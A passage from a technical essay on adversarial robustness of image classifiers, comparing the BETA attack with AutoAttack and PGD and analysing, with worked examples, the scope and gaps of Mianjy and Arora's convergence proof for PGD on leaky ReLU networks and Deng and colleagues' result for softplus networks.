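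With two classes, BETA has only one wrong class to target, so it minimises the margin and has the same best attack as the logistic and reflected losses. Its gradient factor is 1 at every margin, and the reflected loss's factor is 0.9933 at margin 5. On confidently classified inputs, BETA is therefore almost the same attack as PGD on the reflected loss.

The equivalence with the 0-1 loss holds only if the attack finds the true maximum of each M_j, which it can do for a linear classifier. Deciding whether some allowed input makes M_j positive for a network with one hidden ReLU layer is as hard as the verification problem that Froese and colleagues studied, and BETA's gradient steps can stop at a poor local maximum, as in any gradient-based attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) leaves a convergence analysis of BETA for future work.

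He also points out that, with K classes, BETA computes about K perturbed inputs for each training example and discards all but one. The 2023 paper offers a smoothed variant in which every perturbed input contributes to the parameter update, with more weight given to those with larger negative margins. Robey and colleagues describe the smoothed objective, (1/μ) log Σ e^(μM_j) with a constant μ > 0, as a lower bound on the largest M_j, but it is an upper bound, which matters for any proof that builds on it. At μ = 1 the objective rises and falls with cross-entropy, so an attack that maximised it would bring back the original mismatch. The paper's algorithm avoids this mismatch because it still attacks each class separately and uses the smoothing only to weight the perturbed inputs.

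### BETA's results against AutoAttack

Robey and colleagues compared BETA with AutoAttack, the standardised set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled, on nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 classifiers. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255. BETA ran for 30 steps from one start, and AutoAttack ran for 100 iterations with five restarts. Every classifier was slightly more accurate under BETA than under AutoAttack, by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points. The strongest classifier's accuracy was 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack. BETA was on average 5.11 times faster.

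It is less clear that BETA's results come from its new objective. The comparison also includes APGD-T, an existing attack that targets wrong classes one at a time and is part of AutoAttack. With the same 30 steps and single start, APGD-T did at least as well as BETA on all nine classifiers. The benefit seems to come from attacking classes separately, which earlier attacks already did.

BETA does not consistently outperform plain PGD. Robey and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with 10-step PGD and then attacked two saved versions of it, the one that did best on validation data and the one from the end of training. On the best version, accuracy was 46.7% under 10-step PGD, 45.9% under 40-step PGD and 43.6% under 10-step BETA, so BETA found mistakes that even 40-step PGD missed. On the final version, accuracy was 39.9% under 10-step PGD and 40.2% under BETA, although BETA ran an attack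 for each of the nine wrong classes.

The clearest gain came from training with BETA, which reduced robust overfitting, a loss of robustness late in training that is common with PGD. Between the best and final versions of each network, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 46.7% to 39.9% with PGD training, but only from 45.7% to 45.4% with 10-step BETA training. Robey and colleagues conclude that the mismatched loss causes robust overfitting. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because BETA also uses several times as much computation on every image. The results don't support their stronger claim that training on a surrogate is ineffective. Under APGD, a variant of PGD with an adaptive step size, the best versions of the two networks were 44.4% accurate with PGD training and 44.3% with BETA.

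## Proving convergence for leaky ReLU networks

Theorem 3.2 of Mianjy and Arora compares the point that PGD returns with the best attack x*, for any number of neurons. The network has m leaky ReLU neurons with slope α, fixed output weights of +κ or −κ, and no biases. PGD takes T steps on the reflected loss, starts at the input x itself, and returns whichever visited point has the lowest margin. Let z* be the margin at x*, ẑ the margin at the returned point, ‖W‖ the Frobenius norm of the hidden weights, and

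p(z) = −ℓ′(z) = 1/(1 + e^z)

the negative derivative of the logistic loss. This is also the probability that a logistic model gives to the wrong label at margin z, so a successful attack has p above ½.

Suppose that the step size η is at most 1/(κ²m‖W‖²), and that x* is β-effective, meaning z* ≤ −β‖W‖, for some β ≥ 2ν(1 − α)κ√m. Then

p(z*) ≤ 2p(ẑ) + 4ν²/(ηT)

The last term vanishes as T grows, so the returned point has at least half the wrong-label probability of the best attack. The condition on β excludes cases where the label flips only slightly, and it disappears when α = 1.

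### A network with two hidden neurons

Take α = 0.9, κ = 1/√2, hidden weights (2, 0) and (0, 2), and output signs + and −, so that

f(x) = [σ(2x₁) − σ(2x₂)]/√2

The input is (0.6, 0.2) with label +1 and budget 0.5. Here κ²m‖W‖² = 8, so the theorem allows step sizes up to 0.125. With a step size of 0.125, PGD reaches the best attack in four steps.

| Steps taken | Point | Margin | Distance to x* |
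|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.600, 0.200) | 0.566 | 0.500 |
| 1 | (0.487, 0.313) | 0.247 | 0.341 |
| 2 | (0.388, 0.412) | −0.034 | 0.200 |
| 3 | (0.301, 0.499) | −0.280 | 0.077 |
| 4 | (0.246, 0.554) | −0.434 | 0 |

The normalised margin at x* is −0.434/√8 = −0.154, and the theorem requires β to be at least 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the theorem covers this attack. The theorem's additive term is 8/T, which takes 800 steps to fall to 0.01, 200 times as many as PGD needed.

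### The input gradient

The proof follows the distance from the current point to x* and shows that each step shortens it unless the attack has already done well. It starts with a bound on the gradient. Every output weight has size κ and every slope is at most 1, so the gradient of f with respect to the input is no longer than κ(‖w₁‖ + … + ‖wₘ‖). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

G = κ√m‖W‖

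The step-size condition is therefore η ≤ 1/G². In the example, G is 2.83, while the gradient along PGD's path has length 2. The gap can be much wider in large networks. If the output signs are random and independent of the hidden weights, the gradient's typical length is at most about κ‖W‖, which is smaller than G by a factor of √m. The rest of the proof only requires η‖∇f‖² ≤ 1 at the points PGD visits, so with 100 neurons, a step size 100 times larger would then usually be small enough.

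This bound only needs slopes between 0 and 1. It holds for ReLU and softplus too, with or without biases.

### The distance to the best attack

It is easier to work with the negative of the reflected loss, h(z) = log(1 + e^z), which PGD lowers. Because h(z) is the logistic loss at −z, the attack amounts to ordinary training with the label flipped, updating the input instead of the weights.

Let zₜ be the margin at the current point x′ₜ, Dₜ the distance from x′ₜ to x*, and s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) the slope of h. A gradient step moves x′ₜ by −ηs(zₜ)y∇f(x′ₜ), and the projection follows. Euclidean projection onto a closed convex set never increases the distance between two points, and it leaves x* where it is. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses the same property to limit how far a projected step can travel. Here it gives

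Dₜ₊₁² ≤ Dₜ² − 2ηs(zₜ) y⟨∇f(x′ₜ), x′ₜ − x*⟩ + η²s(zₜ)²‖∇f(x′ₜ)‖²

The middle term measures progress towards x*, and the last term measures how much a long step offsets that progress. Since s² ≤ s ≤ h at every margin and η‖∇f‖² ≤ 1, the last term is at most ηh(zₜ).

Bounding s² by the loss the attack minimizes, instead of by 1, guarantees the same additive error in fewer steps. The textbook bound of 1 would force a step size proportional to the target error ε and require ν²G²/ε² steps, which is 20,000 in the example with ε = 0.01. The loss-based bound requires only ν²G²/ε = 200 steps, but its guarantee has a factor of 2 in front of the best attack's loss.

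This argument depends on the shape of the allowed set but not on the activation. An ℓ∞ ball is also convex, so the argument still holds if PGD follows the gradient itself. But x* can then be ν√d away in d dimensions, or 28ν for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and this distance replaces ν throughout the theorem. The argument fails for sign steps because the middle term would no longer contain the gradient. Mianjy and Arora leave these attacks to future work.

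### Homogeneity

The progress term contains an inner product, and the proof has to turn it into margins. Leaky ReLU satisfies σ′(u)u = σ(u) on both sides of zero. Summing over the neurons gives ⟨∇f(x′), x′⟩ = f(x′) for every input, and therefore

y⟨∇f(x′ₜ), x′ₜ − x*⟩ = zₜ − qₜ, where qₜ = y⟨∇f(x′ₜ), x*⟩

The new quantity qₜ is the margin that x* would have if every neuron kept the slope it has at x′ₜ.

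The identity σ′(u)u = σ(u) is equivalent to positive homogeneity, which means that multiplying the input by c > 0 multiplies the output by c. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, state this equivalence for weights instead of inputs, and for every subgradient, so it also holds at kinks. The identity holds at the kink here too, because when a neuron's inner product u is exactly zero, both sides are zero whatever slope the software picks.

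Few activation functions are positively homogeneous. Herbreteau, Moebel and Kervrann (2023) show in *Normalization-Equivariant Neural Networks with Application to Image Denoising* that a positively homogeneous function is determined by its values on the unit sphere. For a function of one variable, the sphere consists of the points 1 and −1, so the activation is a straight line on each side of zero. Both ReLU and leaky ReLU have this form.

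The identity ⟨∇f(x′), x′⟩ = f(x′) does not hold for networks with biases. The two sides then differ by the sum of a_r σ′_r b_r over the neurons, where b_r is the bias of neuron r and σ′_r is its current slope. According to *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), the outputs of ReLU networks with small biases still scale almost exactly with their inputs, except close to the origin.

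Adding biases only changes the notation in this proof, though. Appending a coordinate fixed at 1 to every input lets us treat each bias as the weight on that coordinate. The allowed set is still convex, and projecting onto it cancels any movement in the new coordinate, so PGD takes the same steps as before. The rest of the argument then works with the same G, provided that "β-effective" still means z* ≤ −β‖W‖ with the biases left out of ‖W‖. Mianjy and Arora don't mention this extension.

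A smooth activation causes a more lasting error, which additional PGD steps don't reduce. For softplus, *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) bounds the difference between σ(u) and σ′(u)u by log 2. With 100 neurons and κ = 0.1, these differences can add up to as much as 6.9. A proof can avoid this error by defining qₜ using the tangent plane of f at x′ₜ. The progress term is then exactly zₜ − qₜ for any differentiable network, and the remaining difficulty is the gap between the tangent plane and f at x*.

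### Concavity

The reflected loss is a concave function of the margin, so h is convex and lies above its tangent lines. This gives

s(zₜ)(zₜ − qₜ) ≥ h(zₜ) − h(qₜ)

In words, the progress term is at least proportional to how much cost the attack still has to remove. Substituting this and the bound on the last term into the distance inequality gives the main inequality of the proof:

Dₜ₊₁² ≤ Dₜ² − ηh(zₜ) + 2ηh(qₜ)

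The distance shrinks as long as the current objective value is more than twice h(qₜ). In the example, the first step reduces the squared distance from 0.25 to 0.116, but the inequality only guarantees a reduction to 0.248. Most of the slack comes from the step-length term, which is actually 0.025 but which the proof bounds by 0.127.

This argument fails for the ordinary logistic loss because that loss is convex in the margin and PGD maximises it, so the tangent-line inequality gives a bound in the wrong direction. In the earlier linear network, the margin is 10 at the input and −2 at x*. The logistic loss is 2.13 higher at x* than at the input, but the factor p(10) in the gradient is only 0.000045, so the progress term corresponding to s(zₜ)(zₜ − qₜ) is 0.0005. For the reflected loss, the progress term is 12.0, which exceeds the loss gap of 9.9. A proof for the logistic loss could use a lower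 bound on p instead, but at a fixed step size its step count would grow roughly like e^M for margins up to M, a factor of about 22,000 at M = 10.

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, prove an inequality of the same form for training. They use the distance between the current weights and a fixed set of good weights, and their version of h(qₜ) is the loss of the good weights when each neuron keeps its current on-off state. The logistic loss works there because training minimises it. They keep the comparison accurate by using a wide, randomly initialised network whose weights barely move. This doesn't work for an attack because the network's weights may already be trained, so Mianjy and Arora need another way to control qₜ.

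### Summing over the steps

Adding the main inequality over T steps cancels every squared distance except the first and last. PGD starts at x, so the first is at most ν². The last can't be negative. Dividing by ηT gives

average of h(zₜ) ≤ ν²/(ηT) + 2 × average of h(qₜ)

PGD returns the point with the lowest cost. That cost is never above the average, so the bound applies to the returned point. The bound doesn't necessarily apply to the last point PGD visits, so the theorem doesn't cover an implementation that keeps only the last point.

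A random start does too, and it can lie up to 2ν from x*. The first term on the right would then be four times as large, and the next step would need β to be twice as large.

### Neurons that change sign

qₜ differs from the true margin z* only because of neurons whose inner products have opposite signs at x′ₜ and x*. In the example, no neuron changes sign on the way to x*, so qₜ = z* at every step.

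For a neuron that does change sign, the slopes differ by 1 − α. Its inner product w · x* is on the other side of zero from w · x′ₜ, so it can't be larger in size than the difference between the two, which is at most ‖w‖Dₜ. Summing over the neurons as in the gradient bound gives

qₜ ≤ z* + (1 − α)GDₜ

If Dₜ ≤ ν, the condition on β bounds the error by β‖W‖/2. This is at most |z*|/2, so qₜ ≤ z*/2. Therefore x* still flips the label in the linearised network, with at least half of its true margin.

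The published proof has a gap here because it replaces Dₜ with ν at every step, although two points in the ball can be 2ν apart. Doubling the required β would close the gap, but it would also exclude the example, because the threshold there would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 and x* only reaches 0.154.

A better repair keeps the original condition. By the main inequality, the distance can grow only after a step at which h(zₜ) < 2h(qₜ). Until the first such step, Dₜ stays at or below its starting value, which is at most ν, so qₜ ≤ z*/2. When that step comes, PGD has already found a point with cost below 2h(z*/2), and it will return that point or a better one. If no such step comes, the distance never exceeds ν and the sum applies. In both cases

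h(ẑ) ≤ 2h(z*/2) + ν²/(ηT)

The proof fails for ReLU at this step. With α = 0, the error can reach Gν, which is also the most that any attack in the ball can lower the margin, so no attack on a correctly classified input can be strong enough to meet the condition. The slope of softplus changes everywhere, not only at zero, but its second derivative is at most ¼, so the tangent plane's error is at most κ‖W‖²Dₜ²/8. The same proof works for softplus if |z*| is at least κν²‖W‖²/4, which becomes harder to satisfy as the weights grow.

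The slope also helps PGD in a way the proof doesn't use. Cai, Wu and colleagues note that a slope bounded away from zero guarantees every neuron a non-trivial gradient during training. The same mechanism can free a stuck attack. On the earlier three-neuron network, replacing ReLU's slope of 0 with 0.5 lets the third neuron move the attack across x₁ = 0, and PGD on the reflected loss with step size 1 flips the label on its second step. The theorem doesn't cover this attack, whose normalised margin is about −0.03 rather than the required −0.87.

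### From costs to loss derivatives

The last inequality compares costs, while the theorem compares values of p. To convert, multiply by −1 and take exponentials:

1/(1 + e^(z*/2))² ≤ e^(ν²/(ηT)) p(ẑ)

Expanding the square gives 1 + 2e^(z*/2) + e^(z*), which is at most 2(1 + e^(z*)) because 2e^(z*/2) ≤ 1 + e^(z*). The left side is therefore at least p(z*)/2, and so

p(z*) ≤ 2e^(ν²/(ηT)) p(ẑ)

When u = ν²/(ηT) is between 0 and 1, the theorem follows from e^u ≤ 1 + 2u and p ≤ 1. When u is above 1, the additive term exceeds 4 and the theorem holds trivially. This step uses only the formula for the logistic loss, so it doesn't depend on the activation or the biases.

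In the published version, the final inequality uses normalised weights, but the argument proves it for the actual weights of the network that PGD attacks. A reader who took the normalisation literally could wrongly conclude that ‖W‖ doesn't affect the number of steps. The proof has two other slips, both harmless. The bound on the loss derivative has a maximum that should be a minimum, and one sum is over the neurons that keep their sign instead of those that change it.

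Mianjy and Arora use p because their training proof bounds it. *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2021) uses −ℓ′ itself as a loss for the same kind of leaky ReLU network. This loss is non-negative and falls as the margin rises, and by Markov's inequality the probability of a mistake is at most twice its average. If training makes p small on the points that PGD returns, the theorem guarantees that p is also small on the best attacks.

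### Whether the returned point flips the label

On its own, the theorem can never guarantee that a single attack produces a flip, however many steps PGD takes. A flip requires p(ẑ) above ½, but the theorem's lower bound on p(ẑ) is p(z*)/2 minus an error, which is always below ½ because p(z*) is less than 1.

In the two-neuron example, the inequality does not guarantee that the attack improves on the unperturbed input x. The best attack has p = 0.607 and x has p = 0.362, so x already satisfies the inequality without the additive term.

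The cost inequality from before the conversion is more useful. It guarantees a flip after enough steps if 2h(z*/2) is below log 2, which means a margin at x* below −1.76. Smaller steps relax even this requirement. The factor of 2 comes from the price of a long step, and if η = θ/G² for some θ below 1, the same proof gives

h(ẑ) ≤ [2h(z*/2) + ν²/(ηT)] / (2 − θ)

As θ approaches 0, the first part approaches h(z*/2), which is below log 2 for every negative z*. So for every attack that meets the condition on β, PGD with a small enough step size eventually finds a flip. In the example, a step size of 0.0185 guarantees a flip within 132 steps, and PGD finds one in 14. Mianjy and Arora don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their argument with the repair above.

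### Larger weights need more steps

At the largest allowed step size, the theorem's additive term is 4ν²κ²m‖W‖²/T, so the number of steps needed to reach a given error grows with ‖W‖². Mianjy and Arora summarise this number as O(β²/ε) when κ = 1/√m, which omits the dependence on ‖W‖², but they discuss it separately and note that ‖W‖² can increase throughout training.

Rescaling the hidden weights isolates this effect. In the table, each row uses the largest step size that the theorem allows.

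| Weights multiplied by | ‖W‖² | Step size | Steps for an additive term of 0.01 | Steps until PGD flips the label | Steps until PGD reaches x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.125 | 800 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.031 | 3,200 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.005 | 20,000 | 8 | 27 |

PGD slows down much less than the bound suggests. The allowed step size falls with ‖W‖², but the gradient grows with ‖W‖, so the distance covered per step falls roughly as 1/‖W‖. Larger weights also help the guarantee. With the weights multiplied by 5, the margin at x* is −2.17, below −1.76, so the cost inequality guarantees a flip within 450 steps even at the largest step size.

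Dividing each gradient by its length, as AI Village's tutorial does, removes the growth altogether. The distance inequality then becomes

Dₜ₊₁² ≤ Dₜ² − 2η(zₜ − qₜ)/‖∇f(x′ₜ)‖ + η²

No loss function appears in it, so the concavity step is unnecessary. With η = ν/√T, the same summation and the same treatment of sign changes give

ẑ ≤ z*/2 + Gν/√T

Both G and z* are proportional to ‖W‖, so the number of steps needed for a flip no longer depends on ‖W‖. In the example, 43 steps are enough at every scale of the weights.

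The condition on β implies |z*| ≥ 2(1 − α)Gν, so any T above 1/(1 − α)² guarantees a flip for every attack the theorem covers. For α = 0.9, 101 steps are enough, regardless of the network's width, the size of its weights or the budget. This variant isn't in Mianjy and Arora's paper. It still requires the condition on β, so it covers the same attacks as their theorem.

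## Checking which attacks the leaky ReLU theorem covers

The theorem covers an input only if the best attack on it reaches a normalised margin of −β or lower, where β is at least 2ν(1 − α)κ√m. Mianjy and Arora describe such attacks as making the network confidently wrong, but they don't work out how this requirement compares with what an attack of budget ν can achieve. The NeurIPS conference, which published their paper, lists no correction to it. Unless credited to Mianjy and Arora, the limits below are new calculations from the theorem's statement and proof and have not been peer reviewed.

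### How far an attack can lower the margin

By the gradient bound, an attack can lower the normalised margin by at most νκ√m from its value at x. Under the condition on β, the theorem covers an attack only if it ends at a normalised margin of −2(1 − α)νκ√m or lower. The clean margin must therefore be at most (2α − 1)νκ√m, which is negative when α < ½.

| Slope α | Margin the best attack must reach | Highest possible clean margin | Highest possible clean margin with constant 4 |
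|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.98 | −0.98 | −2.96 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All margins in the table are in units of νκ√m. With a common slope such as 0.01, the theorem covers only inputs that the network already gets badly wrong without any attack. Coverage is slightly narrower for ReLU (α = 0), which Mianjy and Arora used in their experiment with the digits 0 and 1. Their theorem therefore can't explain why the reflected loss turned so many correctly classified digits into mistakes in that experiment.

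For α ≤ ½, the theorem holds even if PGD never moves from its starting point x. The network already misclassifies every input that counts towards the β-robust error, so the margin at x is zero or less. PGD returns the visited point with the lowest margin, so the margin there is also zero or less, and the wrong-label probability p is at least ½. Twice that is at least 1, which is more than p at the best attack. Because the β-robust error counts only misclassified inputs, it is also at most the clean error, so a small β-robust error at these slopes is no evidence that adversarial training has made a network more robust.

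The last column uses a constant of 4 instead of 2 in the condition, because doubling the required β closes the gap in the published proof. This raises the critical slope from ½ to ¾. The earlier repair avoids the doubling only when PGD starts at x, so it does not cover the random starts that are common in practice.

### Most networks need a slope closer to 1

An example with a single hidden neuron shows that ½ is the right critical slope in the worst case. Suppose the neuron's output weight is +κ, the label is −1, and x lies just on the negative side of the neuron's kink. The network classifies x correctly by only a small margin. The attack moves x almost entirely through the region where the slope is 1, so the margin falls by nearly a full unit. For any α above ½, the theorem covers this attack if x is close enough to the kink.

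In larger networks, the margin rarely falls by close to a full unit. A full-unit drop would require hidden weight vectors of equal length whose contributions to the gradient all point the same way at full slope. If the input gradient is never longer than a fraction ρ of its upper bound G = κ√m‖W‖, the margin can fall by at most ρ units, and the theorem can cover a correctly classified input only if α is above 1 − ρ/2.

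With random output signs, the gradient's typical length is about G/√m. A network with 100 neurons then has ρ near 0.1 and needs a slope above 0.95. With 10,000 neurons, the slope must be above 0.995.

Training can align the neurons and raise ρ, but even perfect alignment doesn't bring the critical slope down to ½ when the output signs are balanced. Let half of the neurons have hidden weights u and output weight +κ, and the other half −u and −κ. Each pair contributes

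κσ(u · x) − κσ(−u · x) = κ(1 + α) u · x

so the network is exactly linear at every slope, and PGD walks straight to the best attack. Here ρ is (1 + α)/2, and the theorem covers a correctly classified input only if α is above 0.6. At α = 0.5 it covers none, although no attack could be easier. The condition charges for every neuron that might change sign and ignores that the effects can cancel.

### The two-neuron network again

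The network f(x) = [σ(2x₁) − σ(2x₂)]/√2 is an example. At the input (0.6, 0.2) with budget 0.5, moving to x* lowers the normalised margin from 0.2 to −0.154. Both coordinates stay positive along PGD's path, so the slope α has no effect, and PGD reaches the same best attack in the same four steps whether α is 0.9 or 0.01.

The theorem's coverage still changes. Since κ√m = 1, the required β is 1 − α, and the theorem covers this attack only for slopes of at least 0.847. With the constant 4, the slope must be at least 0.924.

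The theorem's coverage also depends on the attack budget. At α = 0.9, an attack that flips the label exists once the budget exceeds 0.283, but the theorem covers it only for budgets of at least 0.394, or 0.651 with the constant 4. For example, suppose a dataset has two kinds of input, (0.6, 0.2) with label +1 and (0.2, 0.6) with label −1. With a budget of 0.35, the best attack on either reaches −0.047, but the condition requires −0.07. The β-robust error at that threshold is therefore 0%, even though an attack can fool the network on every input.

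### Why shrinking the output weights doesn't help

Mianjy and Arora do address the size of β. Their Corollary 3.6 promises guarantees for any β above zero, however small, by setting

κ = β/(2ν(1 − α)√m)

With this choice, the condition on β holds with equality. But κ multiplies the whole output, so it shrinks every normalised margin and the threshold by the same factor.

In the two-neuron example, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 means dividing κ by ten. The best attack's normalised margin then moves from −0.154 to −0.0154, which is still 54% past the threshold, and any attack that fell short before still falls short. The threshold stays at 2(1 − α) in units of νκ√m, so for given hidden weights and output signs, exactly the same inputs count towards the β-robust error at both values of β.

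The change also has little effect on training. The network's output depends on κ and W only through the product κW. If R bounds the length of the inputs, the largest step size the corollary allows for the weights is equivalent to a step size of 1/(m(R + ν)²) on κW, which does not depend on κ. The attack's largest step size also depends only on κ‖W‖. So at these step sizes, choosing a smaller κ has the same effect as starting the original training from smaller weights.

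The corollary also appears to contain a misprint that would give anyone implementing it the wrong number of attack steps. It requires at least 2(1 − α)²/(β²‖W‖²ε) steps, where ε is the target error. Substituting its κ and its largest step size into the main training theorem gives 2β²‖W‖²/((1 − α)²ε) instead, so the printed formula has the factor β²‖W‖²/(1 − α)² inverted. For the two-neuron weights with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the printed formula gives 25 steps and the substitution gives 1,600. At β = 0.01, the printed number rises to 2,500, while the correct one falls to 16.

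That fall comes from the scale of the output, so it is less encouraging than it looks. When κ is tiny and W stays the same, every margin is close to zero and every p is close to ½, which makes an inequality with a factor of 2 easy to satisfy.

### When the bound guarantees a label flip

The theorem's final inequality never guarantees a flip, even for an attack that meets the condition on β. An inequality from the middle of the proof, h(ẑ) ≤ 2h(z*/2) + ν²/(ηT), guarantees one after enough steps of the largest allowed size if z*, before normalisation, is below 2 log(√2 − 1) ≈ −1.76. For example, with α = 0.9, κ√m = 1, a budget of 0.5, weights with ‖W‖ = 15 and a best margin of −3, the normalised margin is −0.2, which meets the condition on β with either constant. The largest step size is 1/225, so the last term is 56.25/T. The first term, 2h(−1.5), is 0.403. A total below log 2, or 0.693, guarantees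 a flip, so the last term must be below 0.290, and 194 steps are enough.

With unlimited steps, the cost inequality puts the returned margin at −0.70 or lower in this example. The theorem's final inequality only puts it at log(1 + 2e^(−3)) = 0.095 or lower, which still allows a correct prediction.

The two-neuron network's best margin is only −0.434 before normalisation, but smaller steps relax the threshold. At a fraction θ of the largest allowed step size, the threshold is 2 log(2^(1−θ/2) − 1), which is −0.77 at half the largest step and −0.14 at a tenth. For the two-neuron example, any step size below 0.037 guarantees that the flip eventually happens.

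### One gradient step already flips the label

A much simpler attack makes these step counts unnecessary. Take one step of length ν from x in the direction in which the margin falls fastest:

x₁ = x − yν∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖

PGD moves to this point first if its step size is large enough to leave the ball. Write z₁ for the margin there. Then, for any leaky ReLU network of the kind in the theorem,

z₁ ≤ z* + (1 − α)νκ√m‖W‖

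To see why, we can freeze every neuron's slope at its value at x. By homogeneity, the frozen network has the same output as the real one at x. It is also linear, so x₁ is its best attack in the whole ball, and its margin at x₁ is no higher than at x*.

The last step is to bound the error from freezing the neurons. A neuron that changes sign between x and another point of the ball has a higher output there than its frozen version, because leaky ReLU is convex, and the difference is at most (1 − α)‖w_r‖ν. This extra output can raise the real margin at x₁ only if y a_r is positive, and can lower the real margin at x* only if y a_r is negative, so each neuron can widen the gap between z₁ and z* at only one of the two points. Adding these contributions over all the neurons and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the bound.

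Now compare the error term with the condition on β. The condition makes |z*| at least 2(1 − α)νκ√m‖W‖, which is exactly twice the error. So z₁ is at most z*/2, and a single step flips the label for every attack that the theorem covers. (The gradient at x can't be zero in these cases, because the best attack would then be too weak to meet the condition.)

In the example with ‖W‖ = 15, the error is at most 0.75, so one step reaches a margin of −2.25 or lower, whereas the PGD bound guarantees a flip only after 194 steps. On the two-neuron network, one step lands exactly on x*. PGD with normalised gradients needed 101 steps at α = 0.9 for the same guarantee.

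I think the theorem's most serious limit is that it applies only where one gradient step is enough, since people use PGD because one step often isn't. This limit also explains why the convergence guarantee doesn't contradict the hardness results. A gradient step takes very little time, so unless P = NP, the hard cases must contain flips that fail the condition.

### Why β = 0 is out of reach

Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that their analysis covers ordinary robust error (β = 0) only for linear networks. They explain that in finite time, an iterative attack such as PGD is only guaranteed to come close to the best attack, so if the best attack barely flips the label, the time needed to find a flip can grow without bound.

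That difficulty is real, but the condition in the theorem comes instead from neurons that change sign, which can stop PGD permanently. The threshold 2ν(1 − α)κ√m doesn't depend on the number of steps T, so letting PGD run forever doesn't lower it.

The three-neuron network on which PGD first got stuck shows this at the common slope of 0.01. The third neuron now contributes to the gradient everywhere, but too little to move the attack across x₁ = 0. PGD starts from the same input with the same budget of 0.5 and ends at a margin of 0.206 with any fixed step size and either loss.

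The best attack lies on the other side of the kink and flips the prediction, with a margin of −0.277, or −0.084 after normalisation. Running the attack longer from that start would never find it. The theorem would require a normalised margin of −1.71, which in size is almost twice the largest fall that any attack with this budget could cause.

For a linear network, by contrast, PGD takes no longer to find a marginal flip than a decisive one if the gradient and the steps are the same. It moves in a straight line from x to the surface of the ball, which it reaches at x*.

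### A guarantee for nearly linear networks

Leaky ReLU is the sum of a linear part and a bend:

σ(u) = ½(1 + α)u + ½(1 − α)|u|

At α = 0.9, the leaky ReLU is 0.95u + 0.05|u|. The theorem is informative about correctly classified inputs only when the bends are small relative to the attack's effect on the margin. In the linear case (α = 1), the condition on β disappears and the theorem covers every flip, but its inequality keeps the factor of 2 and the additive error. The one-step bound has neither the factor nor the error, and it reduces to the closed-form attack at α = 1.

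Later papers from Arora's group assume an attack of a given quality instead of proving that PGD finds one. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, let the training algorithm use the exact best attack at every update after the first. They describe the 2023 guarantee as limited to data that some classifier can fit robustly, without mentioning the condition on β.

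Zhang, Wang and Arora require less of the attack in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*. It must return an input whose logistic loss is within a chosen error of the maximum, and they treat this error as reducible with more computation.

Mianjy and Arora's inequality doesn't guarantee such an attack. If the lowest margin an attack can reach is −100, the inequality still allows PGD to return a point with a margin of zero, where the logistic loss is 0.69 instead of 100. The one-step bound limits the shortfall to (1 − α)νκ√m‖W‖ at every input, with no condition on β, but this limit grows with the weights and extra steps don't shrink it. Zhang and colleagues also assume a smooth activation, and leaky ReLU isn't smooth.

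## Proving convergence with smooth activations and random weights

The leaky ReLU theorem covers arbitrary weights, so its proof must account for the worst case when neurons change sign. With random weights, the effects of those changes mostly cancel. Deng and colleagues proved that PGD converges at the start of training for networks with random weights and a smooth activation, without assuming anything about the data distribution.

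Their network has d inputs and m softplus neurons. Each hidden weight is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/d, and each output weight is +1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. PGD starts at a random point of the ball and maximises the squared loss (y − f(x′))². The theorem has four conditions:

- the width m is at least of order d^(5/2);
- the budget ν is below a limit of order 1/(log m)²;
- the step size η is below ν² and below a limit of order 1/(log m)²;
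- the prediction error |y − f(x′)| stays between two positive constants throughout the ball.

Under these conditions, with high probability, PGD reaches a point on the surface of the ball within O(η^½) of a local maximum of the loss in O(η⁻²) steps. If the step size then shrinks in proportion to 1/s, where s is the number of further steps, PGD converges to that maximum, and its squared distance from the maximum also falls at a rate of 1/s.

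The paper leaves the constants in these limits unspecified. If they were all 1, a network for MNIST's 784 pixels would need 17 million neurons, and the budget would have to be below 0.0036. The step size η would be at most 0.000013, so η⁻² would be at least about 6 billion.

### Why the error must stay away from zero

The gradient of the squared loss is 2(f − y)∇f, which is zero wherever the prediction equals the label. The fourth condition excludes such points. It also keeps the sign of y − f the same across the ball, so raising the loss always moves the output in the same direction.

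That direction isn't always harmful. If the label is +1 and the output is 1.2, the squared loss grows as the output rises, so the attack strengthens a correct prediction. For an input of length √d, the output of a wide random softplus network is roughly Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.96, so it exceeds 1 in about 15% of draws of the weights.

The logistic loss avoids this problem. Deng and colleagues note that their proof extends to any loss whose second derivative is bounded and whose derivative with respect to the output has an absolute value between two positive bounds. The logistic loss meets both requirements on any ball, although the lower bound gets very small when the network is correct with high confidence.

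### From the inside of the ball to its surface

The leaky ReLU proof relied on homogeneity to compare each step directly with x*. Softplus isn't homogeneous, so Deng and colleagues instead track whether each step raises the loss, which requires second derivatives. A gradient step raises the loss by η times the squared length of the gradient, minus a correction of order η² that depends on how fast the gradient changes.

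With random weights, the gradient of f is longer than some positive constant everywhere in the ball, and the second derivatives of f are at most of order log m. A step that stays inside the ball therefore raises the loss by at least order η. Since the loss is bounded, PGD must soon reach the surface.

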